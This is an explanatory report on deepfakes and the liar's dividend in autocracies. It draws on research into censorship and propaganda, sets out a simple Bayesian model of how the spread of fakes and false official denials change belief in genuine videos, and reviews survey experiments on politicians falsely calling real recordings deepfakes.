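# Synthetic media and the liar's dividend in tightly controlled information environments

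## How autocracies control information, and what deepfakes add

Synthetic media are images, audio, video or text that generative AI has made or altered. A deepfake is synthetic audio or video that appears to show a real person or event. Once people know that convincing fakes exist, someone caught on a genuine recording can claim that it is fake. The liar's dividend is the benefit that person gains from the false claim.

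Much of the worry about deepfakes has focused on democracies. In a tightly controlled information environment, by contrast, the state owns, censors or intimidates most news sources, and independent checking is hard or dangerous. A government there can put a denial on every television channel, but many of its citizens may already assume that it lies, so it isn't obvious whether generative AI strengthens or weakens its control over information. The effect on what people believe may also differ from the effect on what they are willing to say or do. Someone can be quite sure that a video of soldiers shooting protesters is real and still tell his colleagues that nobody can know.

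### Control before deepfakes

Talgatova (2026), in *Information Control in Autocracies*, groups censorship, propaganda and repression, which scholars often treat separately, under two strategies. Suppression makes information harder or riskier to find, produce or pass on, through deletions, blocked sites, lawsuits and arrests. Production increases the supply, visibility or plausibility of what the state would rather people saw. In one study she cites, accounts affiliated with the regime made 42.5% of the trending videos on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Some measures do both. When a businessman close to the government buys a critical newspaper, for example, the purchase removes a critical outlet and gives the government a favorable one.

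The political scientist Margaret Roberts (2017), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, described three forms of censorship that work on people in different ways: fear, friction and flooding. Fear means punishing speech so that others censor themselves. Chinese speech laws are vague enough to apply to a great many people, but in practice the state has used them against journalists, activists and users with large followings, some of whom have gone to prison.

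Autocracies use friction on everyone else, making information take more time or money to reach without removing it. Her standard example is the Great Firewall, which blocks selected foreign websites. Anyone can get around it with a virtual private network (VPN), but only about 3–5% of urban residents said in surveys that they used one, and only half of urban internet users knew that the Firewall existed.

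Flooding means burying unwelcome information under large amounts of other material instead of deleting it. Roberts and her co-authors estimated that government workers in China produce about 448 million pro-government social media posts a year under assumed names and concentrate them around crises.

People tend not to notice friction and flooding, which is an advantage for governments that use them. Visible censorship signals that the government has something to hide, Roberts told the political scientist Henry Farrell (Farrell, *China is weaponizing online distraction*). When China suddenly blocked Instagram during protests in Hong Kong, people on the mainland responded by downloading VPNs, which she and a colleague believe happened millions of times. Falsely calling a video a deepfake resembles flooding, since it leaves the video in place and makes viewers work harder to tell good information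 from bad. But unlike quietly deleting the video, it also tells everyone that the video exists.

King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, found that criticism of the state and its leaders, even when vitriolic, did not make a post more likely to be deleted, but discussion of events that might bring people together did. In the first half of 2011, their software collected posts from 1,382 Chinese websites before censors could reach them, and the researchers later checked which had been deleted. About 13% had. They also identified 87 sudden bursts of discussion and compared the share of posts deleted inside each burst with the share deleted outside it. The difference averaged 27 percentage points for events with the potential for collective action, −1 for government policies and −4 for other news. One heavily censored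 burst followed the Fukushima nuclear accident, when people in Zhejiang province rushed to buy salt because of a rumour that the iodine in it protects against radiation. Censors deleted the posts even though they had nothing to do with the state.

The method could not capture self-censorship or posts that filters blocked before publication. *Dilemma of Criticism* also presents a rival view, that the Party bans news that directly threatens its legitimacy. Talgatova cites several later studies in which Chinese censors delete challenges to the Party's primacy even when they call for no action. Still, a censor who allows a good deal of angry opinion but suppresses coordination is evidently worried about more than what people think.

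The economist Sergei Guriev and the political scientist Daniel Treisman give belief a much larger role. In *Informational Autocrats* (2019), they argue that many recent dictators stay in power because citizens come to believe they are able and well-meaning. This belief is mistaken but rational given the information those citizens have. An educated elite sees through it, so the ruler buys off or censors the elite and uses propaganda on the wider public. Open violence would undermine this belief. Among dictators who lasted at least five years, 62% of those who took office in the 1980s had more than ten political killings a year under their rule, compared with 28% of those who took office in the 2000s.

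Guriev and Treisman never claimed that repression had gone away, and they warned that such states can return to it. Russia, one of their main examples, has done so. Treisman told Meduza (2023) that "fear dictatorship" was now the reasonable label for Russia, though it still attempted some manipulation. Guriev wrote for Project Syndicate that once the 2022 invasion of Ukraine went wrong, Putin dropped the newer model altogether and turned to the twentieth-century one, built on fear and comprehensive censorship.

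A ruler who depends on a reputation for competence needs people, or at least the less informed majority, to believe him when he dismisses a real video as a deepfake, while one who rules by fear may only need them to repeat the claim. Propaganda can discourage protest by displaying strength as well as by persuading.

### The liar's dividend

The term comes from two American law professors, Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron. They used "deep fake" broadly, for any highly realistic digital falsification of images, video or audio. (Usage still varies. Among the hundreds of definitions that *What Exactly is a Deepfake?* (2025) collects, some cover only swapped faces and others take in any convincing synthetic content.)

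*Deep Fakes* (Chesney and Citron, 2018) lists many harms in which a fake persuades people that something happened, and ends the list with the denial of something that did happen. It describes two ways for a guilty person to do this. The first is to produce a doctored recording that seems to contradict the accusation. This is risky, but less so where the media are not involved and nobody else has the technical means to expose the fraud. Those conditions fairly describe an autocracy, though Chesney and Citron did not have autocracies particularly in mind. The second is to call the genuine recording a deepfake. This gets easier as the public learns more about fakes, because people who have learned to doubt recordings will doubt real ones too. Perversely, the liar's dividend therefore grows with every successful campaign to educate people about deepfakes.

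*Deep Fakes* goes on to argue that if people lose faith in what they see and hear, truth becomes a matter of opinion and power flows to those whose opinions are most prominent, which makes "greater space for authoritarianism". The passage illustrates this prediction with American politics, in particular President Trump's use of "fake news" against reporters. The prediction also assumes that the public trusts what it sees and hears to begin with. Elsewhere the article observes that provocative fakes will find a ready audience wherever distrust of an institution is already strong. In an autocracy that institution may well be the government. A viewer's prior belief, meaning how likely he thought something was before he saw the evidence, would then favour the video over the official denial, whether or not the video was genuine.

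But a denial can be useful even if it convinces no one. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) makes this point about the International Criminal Court, where a commander faced with a video of an unlawful order can say that someone cloned the audio. The claim has procedural value even if it never persuades the judges. The nearest equivalent outside a courtroom is probably judgement avoidance, in which people decline to say who is responsible on the ground that the truth cannot be known. That may be enough for a government accused of an atrocity.

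### Five ways synthetic media can matter

Denial is one of at least five ways synthetic media can affect an autocracy's control of information, and not all of them favour the state.

The state can deny genuine evidence, which is the liar's dividend in the strict sense. A crude method is for a spokesman to say "that's AI." Pseudo fact-checking, which takes more effort, is state propaganda that copies the form of independent fact-checking to label unwelcome reports fake. Either kind of denial counts as the liar's dividend only if it is false, so a government that correctly calls a video forged doesn't qualify. Outsiders often can't tell at first whether a denial is true.

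The state can also make its own propaganda with AI. Freedom House found that people used generative AI to distort information on political or social issues in at least 16 countries in the year to May 2023, which was probably an undercount (Taipei Times, 2023). The main gain may be volume. According to *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), AI systems did not give rise to authoritarian practices, but they extend their reach and cut their cost, which matters a great deal for flooding. The material need not fool anyone about its origin. *Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025) studied people who make or fight online propaganda in India and Taiwan, and found that deception was not the main reason for using AI. Indian creators often made the AI obvious, which lowered their legal and reputational risk, and AI helped them work across languages. India and Taiwan hold competitive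 elections, so the study is better evidence about the technique than about how an autocracy would use it.

Opponents of autocracies can use the same tools. Saab's *Manufacturing Deceit* discusses civil society groups that use generative AI to counter authoritarian manipulation. But opponents who fake footage of an atrocity, or even enhance real footage, risk discrediting the evidence of others on their side. Common Dreams reports that Iranian authorities tried to dismiss protest footage as artificial after someone used AI to enhance a distant shot of a person confronting the military.

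States sometimes publish genuine footage that people believe is AI-made. Such a recording is a perceived deepfake, whether or not anyone in power has called it fake. The best-known possible examples are Gabon's presidential video and Myanmar's televised confession. In these cases, general doubt about recordings hurts the government, and its own conduct can increase the harm. Sam Gregory, who leads the human rights organisation WITNESS, spoke to Dazed about governments' plans to use deepfakes. According to the article, such use also undermines a government's legitimate announcements among people who are already suspicious of it. A state that relies heavily on synthetic propaganda may therefore find it harder to prove, for example, that its president is alive.

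Finally, the state can decide what counts as synthetic. A government that writes the labelling rules, licenses the fact-checkers and controls provenance data (information attached to a file that records its origin and edits) can simply rule on whether a video is real, without having to win an argument about it. Roberts reports that Chinese citizens mostly oppose censorship of online communication but support government regulation of rumours and false information. This makes the state's power more useful, because deleting a video as a deepfake counts as the kind of control they support. Chesney and Citron opposed a flat ban on deepfakes partly because they worried about selective enforcement, even in the United States.

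### Three positions

Observers disagree about what all this adds up to. They are also, to some extent, talking about different technologies.

Gregory said in the European Science-Media Hub's *A scientist's opinion* (2019) that deepfakes supply new excuses that "license those in power to claim that anything compromising is fabricated". He added that policy-makers were discussing solutions mainly in Silicon Valley, Washington and Brussels, while vulnerable communities in the Global South had suffered most from similar deceptions. In July 2021 he wrote on the WITNESS site about a supposed deepfake that probably wasn't one, and used the case to discuss who has access to detection tools and the skills to use them. *Fortify the Truth* (Gregory, 2023) says that people who document abuses already face government suppression of their material and struggle to prove what they saw, and that AI compounds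 both problems. On this view, doubt can do the damage without a real deepfake ever appearing. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, goes further and credits generative AI with a "qualitative leap" in the control that the largest autocracies exercise, though its claim is as much about surveillance as about the media.

Ben Dubow, a fellow at the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), takes nearly the opposite view. His CEPA article argues that generative AI threatens what he calls narrative homogeneity, the single accepted version of events that autocrats depend on. He was writing about chatbots, not deepfakes, when Google's was still called Bard. In his account, search engines gave predictable results that a censor could block. Social media feeds were more dangerous because they delivered hostile material to people who hadn't looked for it, but governments learned to take over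 the companies and skew the feeds in their favor. A chatbot composes a fresh answer each time, based mostly on text from democratic countries, so it will call the war in Ukraine a war and describe the Tiananmen massacre. Dubow thinks people will listen because they will have come to rely on chatbots for everyday tasks.

China's August 2023 rules require AI-generated content to align with "socialist core values" and prohibit content that threatens state authority (*Position*, 2026). Autocracies can also influence chatbots used abroad. Talgatova describes an audit in which leading chatbots repeated falsehoods of Kremlin origin 33% of the time, apparently because Russian networks had published large amounts of text online for the models to absorb.

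The third position is that AI changes less than either camp supposes. In *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, a comment for the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) accept that democracies face real risks but write that "autocracies are not simply collecting a dividend". Their test case is China, where recorded incidents of dissent have kept rising under one of the world's most advanced systems of digital control. Algorithms can hide complaints about unpaid wages and seized land, but they don't resolve the grievances. Autocracies also need people to trust the party or believe its threats, and that trust may also erode if nobody believes the information around them. Most of the evidence in the comment concerns surveillance, and only this last argument applies to deepfakes.

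Felix Simon and Sacha Altay, whose work Talgatova cites, are similarly cautious about persuasion. Drawing mainly on democracies, they argue that changing minds en masse is hard with any technology and that one more fake adds little when people already have so much content to choose from. Beacken, Trauthig and Woolley (2026), in *Generative AI, propaganda, and digital authoritarianism*, compare six countries with weakening democracies and criticise scholars for often assuming that AI has a transformative impact while overlooking the local politics that shape propaganda. Carrozza and colleagues make one large exception to their scepticism. They judge that AI is on balance more of a help than a constraint for governments that are only now turning autocratic, because these can buy much of the equipment ready-made. China, by contrast, built its system over decades on top of a dense network of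 neighbourhood committees and local police.

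## When a distrusted government calls a video fake: propaganda research and a simple model

A government that dismisses a video as fake is asking people to trust its word over what they have just watched. Political scientists were studying how far people trust such governments long before deepfakes existed, and their findings do not all agree. In some of this research, a government loses its audience when it lies, while in other work people stay with state media because they like what they hear or never look elsewhere.

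### What lying costs

Gehlbach and Sonin's *Government Control of the Media* (2008) models a ruler who uses television to get people to do something that may leave them worse off. The paper calls this action an investment, but it could be turning out for a rally. A citizen benefits from investing only if conditions are good. He doesn't know whether they are, and he starts out too pessimistic to invest. Watching the news might change his mind, but it takes time. He knows how slanted the station is, because the government fixes the slant in advance by choosing how often the station will report good conditions when they are bad.

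The government has to let the station report some bad news. If the station always reported good conditions, its reports would carry no information. Nobody would invest because of them, so nobody would bother to watch, and the government could not influence anyone.

The model also gives the best amount of lying for the government. Call the citizen's prior belief that conditions are good θ, and the share of bad situations that the station reports as good b. A viewer who hears good news then believes it with probability θ / (θ + (1 − θ)b). If a successful investment returns r times its cost, a government that cares only about mobilising people sets b at θ(r − 2) / (2(1 − θ)), or at zero if that is negative. If θ is 0.2 and r is 4, the best b is 0.25, and viewers who hear good news are 50% sure of it, which is enough to make investing worthwhile. The audience is a third smaller than an honest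 station's, but viewers hear good news twice as often, so total investment is a third higher. If the government raised b to 0.75, the station would have no viewers left.

In this model, governments lie more when they badly need people to turn out, as before an election, and less when they care about advertising revenue. Gehlbach and Sonin warn that the model fits less well when leaders dictate the coverage of one exceptional story, as the Kremlin did after the Chernobyl disaster. Denying an incriminating video is probably such a case. Still, a government that denies every accusation is in much the same position as a station that reports only good news.

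Viewers need some idea of how false the state's news is before they can discount it, and East Germany in 1989 offers unusually good evidence of how they react when they learn this. West German television reached only some parts of the country. Gläßel and Paula (2019), in *Sometimes less is more*, combined 17,551 approval ratings of East German state media from weekly surveys with daily data on the content of West German news. They could then compare places with and without reception, and follow the ratings as West German coverage changed from day to day. The state was falsifying its news about the wave of people leaving the country, and respondents who could check that news against West German television strongly disapproved of the state's version.

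Those viewers could compare the state broadcaster with a rival. Someone who receives a phone clip from a stranger has much less to check it against. Convincing fakes could help a government most in this situation, by making the outside account as doubtful as its own. Gläßel and Paula also warn that serious news organisations sometimes decline to publish a story because they can't establish that it is authentic, which leaves them open to accusations of censorship. They will have to hold back stories more often as fakes become more common.

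### Audiences that stay

In both accounts, people want accurate news and turn against a government that doesn't supply it. The political scientist Anton Shirikov thinks this describes a minority of Russians. In his view, most of Putin's supporters watch and trust state media because it affirms what they already believe.

Shirikov (2022), in *Rethinking Propaganda*, tested this with three surveys in 2019 and 2020. For the largest, he used Facebook to advertise a quiz that tested how well Russians could spot false news. His sample of 15,637 people made 266,885 judgements about true and false headlines. His later summary of the published article, *Propaganda That Sells*, gives a figure of over 22,000 participants. Putin's supporters were 11 percentage points more likely than his critics to believe stories favourable to Russia or hostile to the West and Ukraine, and 18 points less likely to believe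 critical ones. Only 16% of supporters believed a true report that Putin had given himself lifelong immunity from prosecution.

But they didn't believe everything that flattered the president. A made-up story that California had banned the words "husband" and "wife" convinced 73% of them, but only 23% believed another made-up story, that the Pope had awarded Putin a rare medal for his work for peace. Shirikov's explanation is that only the California story matched their deeply held beliefs. If so, a false denial should also be most convincing when it fits something supporters already believe, such as that foreign enemies are always staging provocations.

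In an experiment within the quiz, Shirikov randomly attributed the same story to a state outlet or an independent one. Supporters were 2–3 points more likely to call it true under the state outlet's name, and he found a similar result in a nationally representative survey of 1,608 people. The effect is small next to the gaps of 11 and 18 points, though the figures aren't strictly comparable, because the experiment changed only a label while the gaps are between two groups who differ in many ways. Still, the state's name seems to add only a little to what supporters would think of a story anyway.

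Even that advantage seemed to disappear among Putin's strongest supporters when the story attributed to the state outlet was critical of Russia, although Shirikov says this evidence is not definitive. A state channel that admitted to an atrocity to look honest might therefore annoy the government's supporters. In his third survey, of 2,100 people, about 80% of strong supporters named at least one state television channel among the outlets they trusted most, compared with about 20% of strong critics. Many supporters recognised that state outlets favoured the government and still considered them accurate, which is hard to reconcile with any theory in which people discount bias when they notice it.

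Blum (2023) reports a compatible result in *Preferring Propaganda*. In what she calls a "blind taste test", regular viewers of Russian state news preferred its content to that of independent outlets even when they didn't know the source. All of Shirikov's surveys predate the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and he cautions that questions about approval of Putin may have become less reliable since then.

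Other people may have no strong attachment to state media but still not look for an alternative. Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, ran a field experiment with 1,800 university students in Beijing. They gave a randomly chosen group free tools for getting around the Great Firewall and followed them for 18 months. Nearly half of this group never used the tools, and hardly any of the rest spent time on blocked foreign news sites.

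Chen and Yang also encouraged some students to read foreign news for four months, first with newsletters about foreign websites and then with quizzes for small cash prizes. SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a Stanford summary of the published article, gives a sample of about 1,400 students. It reports that the encouraged students went from spending almost no time on the New York Times's Chinese site to spending 5.6 minutes a week there. They kept reading after the prizes stopped, and about 23% of the newly exposed students later paid to keep their access.

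This persistence suggests that fear of the government had not held the students back. Chen and Yang think they had underestimated how useful uncensored news would be. Once they read it, they trusted the government less and became more willing to act for political change. When an active reader knew about a censored event, her roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a quiz question about it correctly, but Chen and Yang calculate that this effect was too small to inform the student population as a whole.

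Foreign investigators could therefore prove that a video was genuine without most people in the country hearing about it. Students in Beijing are presumably more likely than most to look for such findings. But Chen and Yang observed them mainly in ordinary times, and the rush for VPNs when China blocked Instagram suggests that curiosity can rise quickly in a crisis.

### Propaganda as a show of strength

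Haifeng Huang, a political scientist who studies China, asks why governments bother with propaganda when people often see through it. He argues that it displays their power. A state that can make every student sit through lectures they despise has shown that it can make people obey. Lisa Wedeen had earlier described official rhetoric in Syria as a display of dominance.

In *Propaganda as Signaling*, Huang (2015) studied students at a Chinese university who had to take political education courses. Only 8% said they studied for them even somewhat actively. After Huang controlled for factors such as overall academic standing, family income and Party membership, students who could recall more of the material were no more satisfied with the government than those who could recall less, but they were less willing to take part in dissent and more likely to believe that the government was strong.

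Huang's comparison is clever, but he did not randomly assign students to pay more or less attention. A broadly sympathetic post on the blog Abandoned Footnotes raised the possibility that better students judged the government's strength more accurately. A reply signed "HF", presumably from Huang, pointed out that he had controlled for academic standing, so he was comparing students of similar ability who had absorbed different amounts of the lecturing. That helps with the objection about ability, but it doesn't rule out every other difference between a student who listens and one who skips class.

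Huang studied political education, but if his explanation also applies to denials, even an absurd denial could be useful to the government, because it shows that the government can make such a claim on every channel without being contradicted there. He has also studied official rebuttals of rumours, which typically did little to win back trust, according to UC Merced's *Study: In China, Misinformation Skews Views of Government*.

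A government also cannot always rely on intimidation when persuasion fails. *Twisted tongue*, an article on Chinese propaganda, argues that both have serious limits in a crisis, when discontent is mounting and people expect the central government to respond. Incriminating videos tend to come out during such crises.

### A model of belief

None of these researchers was studying deepfakes, but a simple model can connect their work to the liar's dividend by separating how common fakes are from how credible the person denying the video is. The two are easy to confuse. The model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

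Suppose a video appears to show soldiers shooting protesters. Let p be a viewer's prior belief that the shooting happened. Let g be the chance that a genuine video would come out if it did happen, and f the chance that a convincing fake would come out if it did not. The viewer can't tell a good fake from the real thing by looking. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, is simplest in terms of odds: a probability of 0.8 is the same as odds of 4, because 0.8 divided by 0.2 is 4. Once the video is out, the odds that the shooting happened are

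p/(1 − p) × g/f

The first fraction is what the viewer thought beforehand, and the second is the strength of the evidence.

Let g be 0.5, since there may have been no camera nearby, or nobody willing to risk sharing the footage. If fakes are rare and f is 0.01, the video multiplies the odds by 50. A viewer who had thought the shooting 20% likely goes from odds of 0.25 to odds of 12.5, or a probability of 93%. If AI makes fakes easier to produce and f rises to 0.1, the same video multiplies the odds by only 5, and he ends up at 56%. For a viewer who had thought the shooting 80% likely, the same rise in f lowers the final probability from 99.5% to 95%.

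The video is identical in each case and may well be genuine, but it is now weaker evidence because someone making a false accusation could produce one just like it. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) uses the same formula to explain false positives in AI-assisted science, and also attributes most of the change to the denominator. Better cameras can't make up much of the loss, because g can't exceed 1. Raising g from 0.5 to 1 would double the strength of the evidence, whereas the rise in f from 0.01 to 0.1 cut it by a factor of ten.

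Now let the government say the video is fake. The denial multiplies the odds again, this time by

(chance of a denial if the charge is true) / (chance of a denial if the charge is false)

If a government denies all false charges but only half of the true ones, the ratio is 0.5, so a denial halves the odds that the charge is true. If it denies every charge, the ratio is 1, and a denial doesn't change the odds.

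| Viewer's prior belief | Video, fakes rare | Video, fakes common | Fakes common, denial from a government that denies half of true charges | Fakes common, denial from a government that denies everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 93% | 56% | 38% | 56% |
| 80% | 99.5% | 95% | 91% | 95% |

For the sceptical viewer in the top row, most of the drop in belief happens before the government says anything. Belief falls by 37 points simply because fakes have become common. Even a government with no credibility benefits fully from that fall, though its denial adds nothing to it. A denial from a government that people half believe lowers belief by about another 18 points. When fakes were rare, the same denial would have lowered it by only 7 points, from 93% to 86%. A lying government therefore gains more from a reputation for occasional honesty as fakes spread, at least with viewers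 who were unsure to begin with.

This may seem to give autocrats a reason to confess now and then, but a government that always denies false charges effectively admits any charge it doesn't deny. Denying everything makes each denial worthless, but it also means that silence never gives anything away. People could even be right to take a denial as confirmation. If a government ignored most false rumours and rushed to deny true ones, say denying 45% of the false and 90% of the true, a denial would double the odds that a rumour was true and raise the sceptical viewer's belief in it from 56% to 71%.

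Distrust of the state thus weakens the liar's dividend, because it tends to raise p and makes denials less convincing, so citizens who trust the state are the more promising audience. The effect of fakes alone is also limited. If f rose to 0.5, the same as g, the video would carry no information, and the two viewers would return to their prior beliefs of 20% and 80%. That would do little for a government whose citizens already think the worst of it.

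In practice, f and the denial are not quite independent. Belief depends on the viewer's own estimate of f, and state television can raise that estimate by showing how easy it is to clone a voice or swap a face. A viewer who completely distrusts the presenter can still learn from the demonstration. More footage, however, strengthens belief if it is independent. With f at 0.1, a second independent video of the shooting would raise the sceptical viewer's belief from 56% to 86%. Reposts of the same clip don't count as independent, nor do several fakes from one source.

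### When the official video is real

By the same arithmetic, the possibility of fakes can also hurt the government. Suppose people suspect that their leader is gravely ill or dead, and the state releases a genuine video of him looking well. Viewers believe the state would release a genuine video with probability 0.9 if he were well, and a fake with probability 0.05 if he were not. A viewer who thought it 30% likely that he was well would think it 89% likely after watching. If the chance of a fake were 0.45 instead, she would reach only 46%, so she would still think he was probably not well. For a viewer who started at 90%, the same change lowers the final figure much less, from 99% to 95%.

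In the shooting case, f concerned fakes that anyone hostile to the government might make. Here it concerns fakes that the government itself would make, so a reputation for deceit directly weakens the video as evidence. Distrust hurts the government in two ways, because the people who think it most likely to fake a video also tend to be those who already doubted that the leader was well. An opponent of the government can gain a liar's dividend by calling the genuine video a deepfake.

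Releasing no video would be even worse for the government in this example than releasing one that many people won't believe. If a healthy leader appears on video nine times out of ten, his absence is strong evidence that something is wrong. Without a video, the doubtful viewer's belief that the leader is healthy would fall from 30% to about 4% if fakes are rare, and to about 7% if they are common.

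### Another way to calculate it

Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, also treat the liar's dividend as a problem in Bayesian inference, in a chapter on elections. They calculate the probability that a political recording is genuine when it has passed a deepfake detector and carries no provenance data. If π is the share of political recordings in circulation that are synthetic, c the share of genuine ones that carry provenance data, s the share of fakes that the detector catches and e the share of genuine recordings it wrongly flags, the probability is

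(1 − π)(1 − c)(1 − e) / [(1 − π)(1 − c)(1 − e) + π(1 − s)]

In the model, the detector wrongly flags a share e of genuine recordings, set at 5%. With no provenance data and a detector that catches 70% of fakes, a recording that passes is 97% likely to be genuine when one in ten recordings is synthetic, and 88% likely when three in ten are. A detector that catches 90% of fakes raises the second figure to 96%. But if 90% of genuine recordings carried provenance data, a recording without it that passed the better detector would be only 69% likely to be genuine, with three in ten still synthetic, because few genuine recordings would lack the data.

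Darapaneni and colleagues think this is how the system should work, since it encourages people to sign what they film. That seems right for a campaign that wants voters to believe its videos. But someone filming the police in a dictatorship may have good reasons to remove any information about the device, and their video would be less credible as a result.

They define the liar's dividend as one minus the probability that the recording is genuine. Everyone accused by the same recording therefore has the same dividend, whether he lies habitually or has never lied, and whatever the viewer thinks of him. This is reasonable for their purpose of comparing countermeasures such as labels and detectors, but it leaves out much of what distinguishes one autocracy from another. They concede that most voters may not revise their beliefs as the formula requires. The dividend would then be "collected by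 the denier rather than paid by the believer", as a licence to disbelieve genuine recordings.

### Loyalty and action

The same concession applies to the model of the shooting, because there is no typical viewer. Suppose a supporter of the government thinks a massacre only 5% likely beforehand and a critic thinks it 80% likely. When fakes are rare, the video raises the supporter's estimate to 72% and the critic's to 99.5%, so both now think it happened. When fakes are common, it raises the supporter's estimate to only 21% and the critic's to 95%. The two sides then stay about as far apart as they were before the video, and an average of their beliefs would hide this.

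This can happen even if both of them reason perfectly. Real people also reason from loyalty and interpret evidence to suit the conclusion they prefer. Someone might decide that f is high for videos that embarrass his own side and low for those that embarrass the other. Bocskay's *Why Misinformation Thrives in Autocracies* describes a national survey about six misleading claims from Turkey's 2023 election campaign. Government supporters were more likely to believe the claims against the opposition, and opposition voters were more likely to believe those against the government. One of the claims against the government was that Russia had been involved in fabricating videos aimed at the opposition, so loyalty can also affect whom people believe is making fakes.

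The survey doesn't show how much of this came from loyalty and how much from what people had been watching. According to Bocskay, government supporters chose pro-government channels 80% of the time, and opposition voters often came across those channels too. Shirikov's experiment comes closer to isolating trust because he randomly varied the outlet's name and kept the story the same. Even so, a supporter who believes Channel One over an independent station may do so out of loyalty or because they think it is the better source.

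Another problem is that the model covers only what people believe. Whether they join a protest also depends on the likely punishment and on how many others will come. Shirikov cites research suggesting that propaganda can make citizens overestimate how many of their fellow citizens believe it. A denial might therefore keep people at home even if almost everyone privately rejects it, because each person thinks the others believe it.

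In a survey experiment reported in *The Pathology of Hard Propaganda*, Huang found that crude, heavy-handed messages from a propaganda campaign then under way in China could worsen people's opinion of the government while making them less willing to protest against it. Huang thinks this helps a government stay in power in the short term but harms its prospects later, because it uses up legitimacy that the government may need when its power to intimidate weakens.

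## Experiments on false deepfake claims in the United States and Germany

Researchers can test the effect of a false deepfake claim by showing people a genuine recording, followed by either a denial that it is real or some other response, and comparing the results. The best-known experiments of this kind took place in democracies and used ordinary political embarrassments, such as an offensive remark or a drunken speech.

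### Denials in five American surveys

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults, run between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned of a real offensive remark by one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans. Some participants watched a clip of the remark and others read a transcript. Some then read a reply that the researchers had written for the politician, while others saw no reply.

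The researchers tested two kinds of denial. The first appealed to uncertainty, and Williamson quotes its central line in *How politicians' claims of "fake news" undermine political accountability*: "you can't know what's true these days with so much misinformation out there". Schiff and colleagues based it partly on a remark by Bashar al-Assad, then president of Syria, who had dismissed an Amnesty International report by saying that anything can be forged these days. In the second, the politician rallied his supporters by saying that his opponents would say anything to hurt him and that his supporters knew who was on their side. Participants who had watched the clip read a version of the denial that called the clip a deepfake.

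Both denials worked well against text reports of the scandal. In the first study, 44% of people who read about the scandal without a reply said they would not support the politician, compared with 32–34% of those who also read either denial. When the researchers repeated the study in November 2022, a denial lowered this share from 58% to about 49%. They also combined questions about supporting, defending, voting for and donating to the politician into a single index. Across four studies, the appeal to uncertainty raised this index by 0.17 standard deviations and rallying raised it by 0.21. Political psychologists usually call an effect of 0.1 small and one of 0.2 medium.

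Video was much harder to deny. In the first study, neither denial helped a politician whom participants had seen making the remark. In the repeat, rallying supporters raised the index by 0.14 standard deviations, but the appeal to uncertainty again had no clear effect. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% to 8% between the studies, but greater familiarity is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the appeal to uncertainty relies most directly on people knowing about fakes and should have gained as well. Schiff and colleagues also note that they ran the repeat just after the 2022 midterm elections, when partisan feeling was high, and recruited participants through a different company.

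The comparison between text and video is also imperfect, because a politician can deny a written report just by saying it is wrong, while calling a video a deepfake implies that somebody made the effort to fake it. Both video experiments are at least four years old. Convincing fakes were much harder to make then, and participants had probably seen few of them.

### Belief, support and trust

The first, second and fourth studies found no significant change in whether people believed the scandal, although support for the politician clearly rose in two of them. The researchers suspected that their question was ambiguous, so in the fifth study they asked whether the politician "really said" the words. Belief fell from 44% without a reply to 36% after the appeal to uncertainty and 35% after rallying. All of these participants had read text.

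Some of the rise in support may still have had nothing to do with belief. Schiff and colleagues suggest that a politician who attacks the media can come across as a fighter. People can also accept the premise of a denial without believing the denial itself. *Supporting Material for "The Liar's Dividend"*, the article's appendix, reports that among readers of the appeal to uncertainty, 81% of those who believed the politician agreed that it is hard to know what is true these days, as did 74% of the rest. For a government that hopes for judgement avoidance, people who don't believe its denial but agree that the truth is hard to know may matter more than those it convinces.

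In the third study, with 2,996 participants, the politician appealed to uncertainty, simply denied the remark or apologised for it. The appeal to uncertainty earned 0.10 standard deviations more support than the apology. The simple denial did not do significantly better than the apology or significantly worse than the appeal to uncertainty. This complicates the idea of a liar's dividend, since the study did not show that mentioning misinformation works better than a simple denial. Schiff and colleagues reply that simple denials may have become more effective now that fake news is widely known, but their study could not test this.

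Participants' party affiliation gives some idea of how distrust affects a denial. The researchers assigned politicians at random, so a Democrat was as likely to read about a Republican as about a Democrat. Rallying, in which the politician's reply attacks opponents, raised support by 0.28 standard deviations among members of the politician's own party and by 0.17 among members of the other party. The second increase surprised the researchers, since the attack might well have annoyed members of the other party.

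The article's appendix breaks down the third study in the same way. Compared with an apology, a simple denial lowered belief in the scandal by 0.39 standard deviations among the politician's own party but by only about 0.06 among the other party. An appeal to uncertainty lowered it by 0.34 and 0.21, respectively. This is roughly what the model of the shooting video would predict, since people give little weight to a distrusted man's word, but he can still remind them that fakes exist, which they know to be true. However, the estimates for these subgroups are rough, and the gap between 0.06 and 0.21 could easily be due to chance. People who dislike the other party also feel a much milder distrust than people who have watched a government lie for twenty years.

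Schiff and colleagues expected the denials to reduce trust in the media but found that, compared with silence, they did not. Trust may already have been too low to fall much, since only 23–33% of participants who saw no reply said they trusted the media. Trust was 0.12 standard deviations lower after the appeal to uncertainty than after an apology, but the apology may have raised trust by confirming that the journalists were right. A single denial in a survey is also a weak test of what years of such denials might do.

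In the second study, some participants read the politician's appeal to uncertainty and then a fact-check, in which a supposedly non-partisan organisation said it had found evidence that he did make the remarks. The appeal alone raised support by 0.08 standard deviations, and this gain disappeared when the fact-check followed. This is encouraging, but the fact-check had little to reverse, because the original gain was small and of borderline statistical significance.

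### A German experiment with video

In *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel thought it premature to conclude that video is safe from false denials. Half of the American clips were somewhat familiar to participants, and people tend to find information more believable when they have encountered it before. Deepfakes had also improved since 2022, and the public had heard much more about them.

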